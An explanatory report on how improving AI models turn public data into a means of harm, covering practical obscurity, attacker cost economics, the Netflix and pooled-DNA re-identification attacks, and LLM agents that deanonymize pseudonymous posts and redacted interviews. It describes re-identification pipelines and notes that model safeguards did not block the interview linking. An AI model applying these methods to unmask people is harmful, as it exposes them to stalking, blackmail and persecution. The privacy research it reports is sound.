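# How stronger AI models turn harmless public information into a means of harm

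## How public information can be harmless until models improve

When a school put class photographs on its website ten years ago, few strangers could use them to harm the children pictured. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reports in *New guidance for parents and carers* that a criminal gang took pupils' pictures from a British school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of the children, and tried to blackmail the school with them. PetaPixel's *UK Schools Told to Remove Children's Photos as Criminals Use AI* (2026) dates the attempt to late 2025.

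It had become easier to make something harmful out of the same photographs. The same holds for much else that people have published without worry, such as pseudonymous forum posts, source code and genetic data. All of it was fairly safe in public because using it against anyone took more skill, time or money than almost anyone would spend. As AI models improve, less of each is needed, so old material can become a means of harm even if it hasn't changed.

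In security research, an attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and use against a person, organisation or system. It normally grows when someone adds to it, such as by connecting a new server or posting a new picture, but it can also grow when attackers gain the means to use what is already there. Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is investigation that uses only sources anyone can consult. Reporters, police officers and stalkers all practise it.

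The baseline is what an attacker could do without a model, and uplift is how much better or more cheaply they could do a harmful task with one. Uplift depends on the attacker, since one who already employs good investigators gains less from a model that does the same work cheaply. For this reason, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) excludes states and studies criminal groups that are short of money and staff.

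### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection public information has because finding, combining or using it takes too much effort. Archivists and lawyers used the term long before language models existed. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *practical obscurity* lists the old barriers around court files: the need to travel to see them, the passage of time, and poor indexes. Putting records online lowers all of these barriers.

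The phrase got its standing in American law from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company a state crime commission had linked to organised crime. The FBI kept "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment, on more than 24 million people. It released the records of three of the Medicos after they died but refused to release the fourth, Charles Medico's. According to the Reporters Committee, the requesters sued in 1979 and the case lasted ten years.

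The requesters argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in a list of arrests and convictions, because these are public events. The Court called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy". It reasoned that almost every fact about a person is known to somebody, so privacy must include some control over how widely a fact spreads. The government had also spent money to collect and index these records, which the Court took as evidence that the individual items were not freely available in any useful sense. If they had been, nobody would have needed the Freedom of Information Act to get them. The Court saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations across the country might turn up and a computerised summary held in one place. It held that a compilation can affect privacy more than all its pieces do separately.

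The justices also considered the passage of time, noting that computers keep information people would otherwise forget. They cited an earlier case about disciplinary summaries that the Air Force Academy had once posted on 40 bulletin boards. A former cadet still had a privacy interest in an episode that colleagues might have wholly forgotten.

All nine justices agreed that the FBI could withhold the file. But the ruling is narrower than its language suggests. It interprets one exemption in one disclosure statute, and in a footnote the Court separates that question from whether the Constitution or tort law protects the same interest. The Court also weighed privacy against one particular public interest, learning what the government is doing, and a private citizen's rap sheet reveals little about that.

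The remedy was also limited because it let the FBI withhold its compilation but left the scattered records as open as before. That protects Medico only as long as finding and combining those records takes a lot of work. Once a machine can do that work for anyone who asks, people can get the same information without going through an agency that could refuse to release it.

Hartzog and Stutzman (2021), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, apply the idea to the web. They call information obscure if its context lacks one or more of four things an observer needs to discover or understand it: search visibility, unprotected access, identification and clarity. A public post can still be obscure if no search engine lists it, it carries no name, or an outsider cannot tell what it is about. Obscurity therefore differs from anonymity, since an observer may know who is speaking and still not understand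 what the speaker means.

A capable model can supply three of Hartzog and Stutzman's four factors when they are missing. It can find a page through its meaning without the right search term, infer who wrote it, and explain a remark that only insiders would have followed. The exception is unprotected access, because a password keeps out a model much as it keeps out a person, unless the model can break in. Hartzog and Stutzman also ask whether a website that adds facial recognition and a search option has broken a promise to people who uploaded photographs when nobody could search them.

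### The attacker's break-even condition

Since obscurity is a matter of cost, a short inequality can express it. Suppose an attacker tries the same scheme on many people. Let *c* be the cost per target, *s* the chance of success and *v* the gain from a target when the attempt succeeds. A thousand attempts cost 1,000*c* and bring in, on average, 1,000 × *s* × *v*. The scheme pays only if

*s* × *v* > *c*

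Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, states the same condition in terms of averages. The gain must be averaged over all attempts, including failures, and the cost must include everything from finding suitable victims to turning a success into money.

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker wants to link embarrassing anonymous posts to their authors and demand money for silence. Two attempts in a hundred succeed, so *s* is 0.02. The population is a million people in three groups. The last three columns give the attacker's average profit or loss per person at three costs.

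| Group | People | *v* | *s* × *v* | *c* = $500 | *c* = $50 | *c* = $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 100 | $50,000 | $1,000 | +$500 | +$950 | +$998 |
| Comfortable | 9,900 | $5,000 | $100 | −$400 | +$50 | +$98 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | $200 | $4 | −$496 | −$46 | +$2 |

If attacking each person costs $500, perhaps the price of a day of a skilled investigator's time, only the hundred rich people are worth attacking, and the attacker makes $50,000. At $50, the comfortable group is also worth attacking, and the total rises to $590,000. At $2, everyone is worth attacking, and the total rises to $3.05 million. About two thirds of that comes from people who were safe at both higher prices, though neither their posts nor the amount they could pay has changed.

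The table is based on the assumption that the attacker can tell the groups apart, which favors the attacker. An attacker who picked people at random would gain an average of $5.05 per attempt before costs, and so would lose money if each attempt cost $500 or $50. Once the cost falls below $5.05, as it does at $2, the attacker can profit without selecting targets.

That matters because choosing targets has been a large part of the difficulty. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must therefore find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else, and few such traits exist. If attempts become cheap enough that one success in 2,000 suffices, the trait needs to be only five times as common.

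The cost of researching people individually helps to explain why so much usable information has gone unused. Herley separates attacks that scale, whose cost per victim falls as the number of victims grows, from those whose total cost rises in step with the number. Spam scales, but attacks that require knowledge of the victim usually do not. Examples include guessing a password from a favourite sports team and finding out where someone went to high school to answer a security question. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the example of pet names. A dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. That expense kept most people safe from this sort of research.

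Some costs, such as those of finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, do not depend on the number of victims. Carlini and colleagues include these in a toy model, where the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. With *N* targets and a fixed cost *F*, the condition becomes *N* × (*s* × *v* − *c*) > *F*. When *F* is high, attackers tend to favour schemes that hit millions of people in the same crude way. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make it practical to attack many people while tailoring the attack to each victim.

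Like Herley's article, the inequality describes people who want money, but someone who wants to find a former partner has only one target and may not care how many hours the search takes. The inequality also shows only when an attack would be profitable, not whether anyone will carry it out. Most people do not commit crimes that would be profitable, and *c* must also include the risk of arrest.

Not every improvement in a model lowers *c* by much. The bottleneck step is the most expensive or difficult step between a piece of public information and a harm done with it. Herley argues that stealing bank passwords was never the hard part of bank fraud. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need intermediaries to move the money out of reach, and the supply of intermediaries limits how much fraud they can commit. Suppose that $450 of the $500 in the example goes on research and $50 on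 collecting the payment. A model that does the research for $1 cuts the total to $51. If research took $50 and collection $450, the same model would cut the total only to $451, and most people would still be too expensive to target.

### Four ways a model can change the condition

A capability gain is an improvement in what AI models can do, or in how cheaply and reliably they do it. Its most obvious effect is to lower *c*. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used models to trace pseudonymous accounts to real people, and their paper, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describes the result largely in these terms. The models picked up the same clues that a skilled investigator would recognise, at a much lower price. The paper concludes that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users.

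A model can also remove the need for skill. For a criminal group that would otherwise hire an expert, this is another cut in cost. But no ordinary budget would help a teenager with a grudge who lacks the skill and is afraid to ask anyone who has it. Lower costs let existing attackers reach more victims. Removing the need for skill creates new attackers, many of whom know their victims and want something other than money.

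Raising the chance of success, *s*, from 2% to 20% in the example above would make the comfortable group worth attacking at the old cost of $500, just as cutting the cost tenfold does. Ten times as many attempts would also end in harm. Attackers can tolerate many errors. Carlini and colleagues observe that if a tenth of attempts fail because the model has invented something, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value, though the same failure rate would rule out many legitimate uses.

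Finally, a model may make possible what nobody could do before. Here *s* was zero, so no value of *v* or *c* could have satisfied the condition. An eavesdropper who has recorded a message in a cipher nobody can break cannot read it, however large the budget, until someone finds a way to break the cipher. Gains of this sort are the hardest to foresee because there are no earlier attacks to learn from. When an attack was possible but expensive, someone has usually carried it out a few times against prominent people, and those incidents show what cheaper versions would look like.

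The cases differ in which of these changes apply, and several can apply at once. Each change calls for different evidence. Researchers can measure a fall in cost by comparing the dollars spent per target with the price of human labour. To show that a model replaces skill, they need to watch unskilled people attempt the task with and without it. Success rates include recall (the share of all findable targets that an attack gets right) and precision (the share of its guesses that are right). A high figure for either is weak evidence of uplift unless researchers have also measured the baseline.

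### Information as output and as input

Debates about AI and public information often confuse two questions. One is whether a model outputs dangerous information, for instance by explaining to a novice how to make a weapon. If the user could have found the same explanation in a library, the model adds little to their ability to do harm, so it is reassuring that the information is already public.

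The other question, which the school photographs raise, is whether a model turns harmless information into a means of harm. Here the information is the model's input, and the fact that it is public is no reassurance, because that is how the attacker got it. Hartzog and Stutzman found that courts have generally treated anything a hypothetical stranger could reach online as public, and so as ineligible for privacy protection. That reasoning leaves out what the stranger can do with the material.

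The two questions also call for different safeguards, meaning measures that keep a model from helping with harm. A developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the dangerous content would appear in the answer. When the danger lies in how ordinary material is used, the requests may look ordinary. A user might ask a model to summarize forum posts or to check code for mistakes, as programmers do every day with their own code. The developer cannot enforce refusals of either kind of request on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

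Public data can reach a model through training as well as through a user's prompt. A model trained on openly published genetic sequences may produce a dangerous design that appears in none of them. Each sequence was harmless when researchers released it, and a search for the design in the published data would find nothing.

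## Film ratings and pooled genetic data, 2006 to 2018

Better statistical methods had already made some published data hazardous before language models existed. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers. In the same years, geneticists were posting summary figures from disease studies. Neither release contained names, and the people behind each believed that nobody could connect the data with a particular person. By the end of August 2008, researchers had shown that this was possible in both cases.

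### Finding a subscriber from a few films

Netflix released the ratings for a contest that offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. According to Mithal (2010), an official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company replaced customers' names with numbers and left out addresses and phone numbers. Each record still listed ratings and their dates. Netflix assured subscribers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't find them reliably in the data, because it had released less than a tenth of its records and had altered some of what it released.

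Researchers already knew that removing names was weak protection. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, calculated from 1990 census data that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth probably singled out 87% of Americans. That figure now looks too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the gap, but suspected it arose partly because the 1990 census gave ages by ZIP code only for a sample of people and in five-year bands. A rough calculation that spreads Americans evenly over ZIP codes and birth dates also gives 87% (American Scientist, 2014), but people cluster in populous areas and large age groups, where they are more likely to share all three details with someone else.

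Film ratings contain nothing like a birth date that an attacker could look up in a voter roll, and for all but the rarest films, hundreds of subscribers gave the same rating. But each person rates only a tiny share of the films available, so the combination is nearly always distinctive. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that for most subscribers, nobody else in the dataset had a list of films that overlapped with theirs by more than half. Their attack has four steps:

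1. Learn a few films that the target has rated, with approximate scores and dates. Some of this may be wrong.
2. Compare these with every record in the dataset. A record earns points for each known film it contains, and more points the closer the score and date are. Rare films count for more.
3. Measure how far the best record's total is above the second best, in standard deviations of all the totals.
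4. Accept the best record if the gap is more than 1.5 standard deviations. Otherwise, declare that there is no match.

A rarely rated film does more to identify a subscriber than a popular one because it eliminates more candidates. Picking one record out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, or the answers to 19 yes-or-no questions. If only 100 subscribers rated a film, knowing that the target was one of them supplies about 12 of those bits, compared with about two for a film that 100,000 subscribers rated. The attack weights each film by one divided by the logarithm of its number of raters, so the first film counts 2.5 times as much as the second. Of the subscribers in the dataset, 90% had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular.

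To test the method, Narayanan and Shmatikov gave the algorithm a few details from records in the dataset and checked whether it could find those records. With eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates that could be off by two weeks, it could single out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to three days, it could single out 68%. Without dates, it singled out 84% when given eight films outside the top 500, six of them correct. When they deleted the target's record and searched again, the algorithm usually reported correctly that there was no match. Releasing only a sample therefore protected subscribers less than Netflix had suggested. The alterations to the data didn't help much either. When the researchers compared two acquaintances' own rating histories with the released records, they found differences in 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

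These percentages apply when an attacker already has the right details about a target, and they don't measure how often an attacker can get them. To explore that, the researchers used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, often under their real names. IMDb's terms restrict automated collection, so they tried only a few dozen users. Two of them matched Netflix records, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations, while for nearly all the others the gap was no more than two. Nobody confirmed the two matches, though gaps that large are very unlikely to occur by chance. In one of the matched Netflix records, ratings of two documentaries showed the person's political orientation, which their public IMDb profile had not revealed.

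The IMDb profiles were already public. The main obstacle had been finding one record among half a million from incomplete and partly mistaken information, and the new method removed it. An attacker still had to learn a few films that someone had seen, but Narayanan and Shmatikov thought a chat with a colleague at the office might be enough.

Narayanan and Shmatikov had a first draft of their paper ready two weeks after the data came out. Netflix called their claims "absolutely without merit", they wrote in *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010). In August 2009 Netflix announced a second contest, which would add personal data such as gender and ZIP codes, Lentini reported in *Netflix Cancels Contest On Privacy Concerns* (2010). The United States has about 33,000 ZIP code areas, so if the second dataset had been as large as the first, gender and ZIP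 code alone would have divided the subscribers into groups of about seven on average.

FTC staff contacted Netflix that October. A lawsuit then accused the company of breaking a federal law that bars video rental firms from publicly sharing customers' film preferences, according to AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010). On 12 March 2010, Netflix announced that it had settled the suit and cancelled the contest (Hunt, *Netflix Prize Update*, 2010). The company also promised the FTC that it would give any future dataset only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use. The FTC closed its investigation the same day without deciding whether Netflix had broken the law.

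None of this protected the people in the first dataset. More than 50,000 contestants had received it, according to The Register's *Netflix cancels recommendation contest over privacy* (2010), and Netflix could not recall their copies. In 2026, AI agents repeated the attack. An identified subscriber also cannot start afresh under a new pseudonym. If the new account mentions enough of the same films, anyone with a copy of the data can trace it to the old record, and so to the person.

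### Finding a person in pooled DNA data

Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of people with a disease (the cases) and people without it (the controls). The comparison covers hundreds of thousands of single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricted access to each participant's data but posted the summaries openly. A summary might show that 31% of the cases' DNA copies had a certain letter at a certain position. Geneticists assumed that nobody could find an individual in such averages.

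Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was possible for someone who already had the individual's DNA profile. Each participant pulls the study's averages very slightly towards their own genes. The test looks for that pull at every position by calculating

*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|

Here *Y* is the letter's frequency in the person, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people have two copies of each position. *P* is its frequency in a comparable reference population, and *M* is its frequency in the study. *D* is positive when the person's frequency is closer to the study's than to the population's.

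Take an invented study of 100 people, and suppose that the other 99 match the population exactly. If the person took part, four positions might look like this:

| Position | *P* | *Y* | *M* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.406 | +0.006 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.198 | +0.002 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.698 | +0.002 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.302 | +0.002 |

The average of *D* is 0.003. In a real study the other 99 people would not match the population exactly, and chance would move each frequency by about 0.03, ten times that average. But chance raises *D* at some positions and lowers it at others, while the person's own contribution always raises it. The test statistic is the average of *D* divided by its standard error, which is 0.03 divided by the square root of the number of positions. With four positions the statistic is 0.2, which is too small to distinguish from chance. With 100 it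 is 1, and with 10,000 independent positions it is 10, far too large to be chance.

Homer and colleagues were mainly interested in forensics, so they tested the method on physical mixtures of DNA. They pooled samples from 41 or 47 people, and in some mixtures added 184 others, so that some contributors supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In all the mixtures of more than 40 people, the method identified every contributor and nobody else. In simulations, it could also detect someone who had supplied 0.1% of the DNA. They pointed out that the same calculation would work on published summaries, but did not try to find anyone in a published disease study.

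NIH took the summaries off the public parts of its databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared, and required researchers to apply for them. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston withdrew similar data, according to a background sheet from NIH (2008). The agency knew of no case in which anyone had used the method against its data. An attacker would need a profile of at least 10,000 of the target's SNPs, which few people outside research could obtain, and would learn only that the target belonged to a certain group, though membership of the case group could reveal a disease. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) acknowledged that the same kind of summaries were already public in journal articles, presentations and other databases, where NIH could not withdraw them.

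A year later, Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, calculated the limits of such a test. Its power depends on the number of independent SNPs divided by the number of people in the study. People inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so a whole genome has only about 50,000 independent ones, however many a laboratory measures. To detect 80% of participants while wrongly flagging 5% of outsiders, an attacker needs about six independent SNPs per participant, which limits the method to studies of roughly 8,000 people. If only 10 of 10,000 candidates had taken part, most hits would still be false, because the test would flag about 8 participants and 500 outsiders. Detecting 99% of participants while wrongly flagging one outsider in a million takes about 50 independent SNPs per participant, which limits the method to studies of no more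 than 1,000 people. Both limits assume a very large reference sample, and they halve if the reference is only as large as the study.

The original statistic also worked badly when the reference sample was small. Visscher and Hill simulated a study of 1,000 people. With a reference sample of the same size, the statistic detected 99% of participants and wrongly flagged 6% of outsiders. With a reference sample of 100, it wrongly flagged 99% of outsiders, because the small sample's frequencies were so far off by chance that almost everyone looked closer to the study.

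Geneticists disagreed about what to do with these results. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) collected five opinions. Martin Bobrow argued that the method could do little harm unless a named person's genetic data was already exposed elsewhere, though he was content to keep the restrictions for the time being. Bruce Weir thought the new calculations confirmed that NIH had been wise to restrict access. *Differentially private genome data dissemination through top-down specialization* reports that Wang and colleagues found an even higher risk in the small sets of statistics that journals routinely print. If Wang and colleagues were right, closing the databases did not remove the greater risk.

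On 1 November 2018 NIH reopened the summaries from most of the studies it supports, as University of Miami's *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy* (2018) announced. NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) explains that, after workshops and public consultations, the agency had concluded that open access had large potential benefits for research and care and posed a low risk to privacy. For example, the summaries help laboratories judge whether a variant in a patient's test result is likely to cause disease, since a variant that is common in healthy people is less likely to be the cause. But in response to NIH's 2017 proposal, three associations representing American universities had written that summaries should stay under appropriate controlled access, according to AAU's *Associations Ask NIH to Clarify Policies on Genomic Data Sharing*.

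NIH kept restrictions for sensitive studies, such as those of geographically isolated populations or of rare or stigmatizing traits. The submitting institution decides whether a study is sensitive, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018).

### Why only one of the risks came to look smaller

An attacker who knows a few of the films someone rated can find that person's record of hundreds of ratings in the Netflix data. Working out whether someone took part in a DNA study requires far more information, because the attacker must first get thousands of data points from the target's genome. Those data points may well reveal more about the target than their participation would.

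Having more people in the dataset also protects each person more in pooled genetic data than in film ratings. A genetic study with ten times as many participants gives an attacker about a tenth of the evidence about each of them. If Netflix had released ten times as many records, an attacker would have needed only about three more bits of information to find the right record, which one more film could supply.

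The reopening in 2018 was still a judgment about likelihood, and one of the original reassurances had weakened. NIH had relied partly on detailed DNA profiles being scarce outside research. But in 2009, Catherine Heeney and her co-authors pointed out in Church and colleagues' collection that companies such as 23andMe were gathering genetic data from the public.

No comparable development made the Netflix risk look smaller. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, list successful attacks from the following decade on location records, credit card data, browsing histories and the style of computer code. They conclude that any dataset with many details about each person is inherently vulnerable. They mainly recommend shifting the burden of proof from privacy advocates, who currently have to show that someone can link anonymised data to individuals,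 to the data's holders, who would have to show that nobody can.

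## Pseudonymous posts and interviews traced to named people

The Netflix attack worked on a table of films, scores and dates. Most of what people publish under pseudonyms is prose, and the old algorithm could not use a remark about a commute or a former employer until someone turned it into structured data. Language models can read such remarks directly. Lermen and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker, first with an agent (a model that can search the web and act over many steps) and then with a system that compares large sets of accounts.

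### Test accounts with known owners

To score a re-identification attack, researchers need to know the correct identities. The owners of truly pseudonymous accounts haven't disclosed theirs, and uncovering them would cause the harm being studied, so Lermen and colleagues used two substitutes.

One experiment started with users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who were not anonymous because their accounts linked to their profiles on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The researchers used a model to remove direct identifiers from these accounts, such as names, personal websites, social media handles and code repositories, and replaced the names of unusual projects with general descriptions. They kept details that many people share, such as a university or a hobby, and names that would lead a searcher to someone else, such as a colleague or a local café. They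 then tested whether the attack could match each account to its owner's LinkedIn profile.

For the other substitute, the researchers split each person's Reddit history into two artificial accounts, which the attack had to pair up. This gave them thousands of pairs known to match, but two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than someone's official and secret accounts do. The researchers never tried to name the owner of a truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit account, and they did not release their code or processed data.

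### An agent that searches the web

The agent received a summary of each stripped Hacker News account, searched the web, and either named someone or abstained. It correctly identified 226 of 338 people and named the wrong person for 25, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work, but they did not test this by giving investigators the same task.

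Results on Reddit were weaker. Among 25 academics whose usernames gave away their real names, the agent identified 13 and got five wrong. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages for résumé advice, it identified nine and got one wrong. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many of the second group's comments were general talk about software engineering, with no employer or project to search for.

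All these people had once connected their accounts to their real names, so they were making little effort to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test accounts are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones and that their recall figures may be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to real attacks, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about careful people. That may be true, but precision would still fall if the agent identified fewer people correctly. If it named the wrong person for 25 of 338 careful users and the right person for only 25, half its identifications would be false.

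### The four stages

Sending an agent after each account gives little insight into why it succeeds, since the search engine does part of the work. For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline with four stages, modelled on the Netflix attack:

1. **Extract.** A model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal, including location, work, interests and details let slip in passing.
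2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then lists the candidates closest to the target.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the candidates on this shortlist with the target and picks the likeliest. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker accepts only matches above some threshold. A higher threshold gives better precision and lower recall.

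In the main test, the pipeline started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's stripped accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An employer or stalker who knew someone's name and wanted to read their pseudonymous posts would be in the same position. (*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can also compile dossiers on named people.) For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. The table gives recall at three levels of precision.

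| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the best version found about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes. Search alone was good at narrowing 89,000 accounts to a hundred, but its similarity scores were a poor guide to which matches were right. Adding the reasoning stage raised recall tenfold at the strictest level. Letting the model reason for longer made no real difference at 90% precision but a large one at 99%, where the attacker needs to tell near-certain matches from likely ones.

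The old method was designed for film ratings, so a comparison on career details puts it at a disadvantage. In a second, fairer test, the researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the site's main film community and in smaller ones, and treated the two sets of comments as separate accounts. Both methods used the same list of films, dates and ratings, which a model had mostly inferred from the tone of the comments. The old method matched almost no users at high precision, while the new one matched 8.5% of users at 90% precision with high reasoning effort and 5.2% with low effort.

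Recall in that test depended most on how many films a person had mentioned in both sets of comments. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for one film mentioned in both sets, 8.4% for two to four, 23.2% for five to nine, and 48.1% for ten or more. Nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both sets, which explains the low overall figure.

The attack became only moderately less effective as the pool of candidates grew. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, while recall for search without reasoning fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowered the full method's recall by about nine percentage points. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% among a million candidates, though no test has used a pool that large.

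People who abandon an account and open a new one are also exposed. For 5,000 Reddit users, the researchers compared comments from before and after a one-year gap, so that shared news events would not reveal the match, and mixed in 5,000 other accounts. The pipeline matched 67% of users at 90% precision and 38% at 99%, while a version of the Netflix method that compared which communities people posted in matched less than 1%. Without a tournament in which a model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible, the pipeline matched 48% at 90% precision. Ranking matches this way requires many targets at once, so it would help someone unmasking a whole forum but not a stalker with one victim.

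### What happens when most targets have no match

In all these tests, every target had a matching account to find. Outside a laboratory, most LinkedIn users have probably never posted on Hacker News, and an attacker who searches for their accounts can only be wrong. Precision therefore depends on π, the share of targets who have a match, as well as on three error and success rates:

- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the attack finds it. This is the same as recall.
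- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the attack picks the wrong account.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom the attack picks any account at all.

Lermen and colleagues combine them as follows:

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

With invented rates of 0.45 for TPR, 0.05 for FMR and 0.01 for FPIR, an attack on 100,000 targets makes 45,000 right guesses and 5,000 wrong ones if every target has a match (π = 1), so its precision is 0.90. If only 1,000 targets have a match (π = 0.01), it makes 450 right guesses and 50 wrong ones about those people, plus 990 wrong guesses about the other 99,000. Precision falls to 450 out of 1,490, or about 0.30, even though the three rates are unchanged.

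If seven in ten identifications are wrong, that may not deter a blackmailer who sends threats by email, but a government that arrested dissidents on such evidence would mostly arrest people who had not written the posts.

An attacker can regain precision by accepting only the most confident matches, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues tested this by expanding the test that split accounts by date to include 5,000 Reddit users who had no match, and by leaving out the tournament. They report that recall at 90% precision stayed at about 9% even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. They conjecture that an attack can still find the few identifiable people in a crowd where almost nobody can be identified.

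The test was too small to establish that the attack could reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one in 10,000 targets had a match. Among ten million targets, 1,000 would have a match, and the attack would correctly identify 90 of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could make only ten wrong guesses, or about one per million targets. The test included 5,000 users without a match. One wrong guess among them would correspond to 2,000 among ten million, and precision would be about 4%. The reported figure must therefore come from a threshold at which the attack made no wrong guesses about those 5,000 users. It shows that some users are very recognisable, but 5,000 are too few to tell whether the true error rate is one in a million or one in ten thousand.

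### Interviews that Anthropic had redacted

On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. The participants included 125 scientists, whom the interviewer asked to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which a scientist seemed to discuss published work, and linked six of them to specific publications. Some of these were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee, while a paper with several authors leaves a shortlist of candidates. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The main obstacle had been the need to know a specialist literature well enough to recognise a project from a loose description,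 and a model with web search removed that need. The models' safeguards did not prevent the linking.

Some participants had criticised their collaborators or admitted doubting their own technical skills. Others described uses of AI that might break the rules of a journal or an employer. Li points out that the risk may grow, because some of the projects were still unpublished and more of the interviews may become traceable when those papers appear.

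Within a day of the release, Li wrote to Anthropic and proposed that it take down or hide the interviews and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. Li thinks participants may reasonably have expected more protection. The script for the general workforce interviews included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Even people who understood that their words would be public could hardly have judged which technical details a model could trace.

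Lermen and colleagues then ran their own agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11 of them and refused or abstained for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the interviews contradicted the scientists' public profiles. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the answers, and a wrong match that fits every detail would look just like a right one. Lermen and colleagues concede that neither their accuracy nor Li's can be fully verified. One reader of their online summary suggested that, of all the tests, these interviews came closest to involving people who wanted to stay anonymous.

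In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. The agent gave a confident answer for 124 in a first pass, but in 60 of those cases it had only found Anthropic's dataset online. After repeated runs, Wen and Li kept 43 matches (3.4% of the interviews), normally requiring the same name in at least three of four runs. This removes lucky guesses, but not mistakes that the agent makes consistently.

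### Interviews with known subjects

To get answers they could check, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews about real people. They chose people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives, and had linked to pages about themselves. A model used facts from those pages to write interviews about AI at work, leaving out direct identifiers or describing them indirectly. Reviewers then redacted any that remained. Thirty people tried to tell a sample of these interviews from Anthropic's real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

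Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, meaning models with different settings for reasoning and web search. The best five each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the subjects, and two of them used open-weight models. The hard part was finding the right page, since the models identified the person 91% of the time once the subject's name appeared in a search result.

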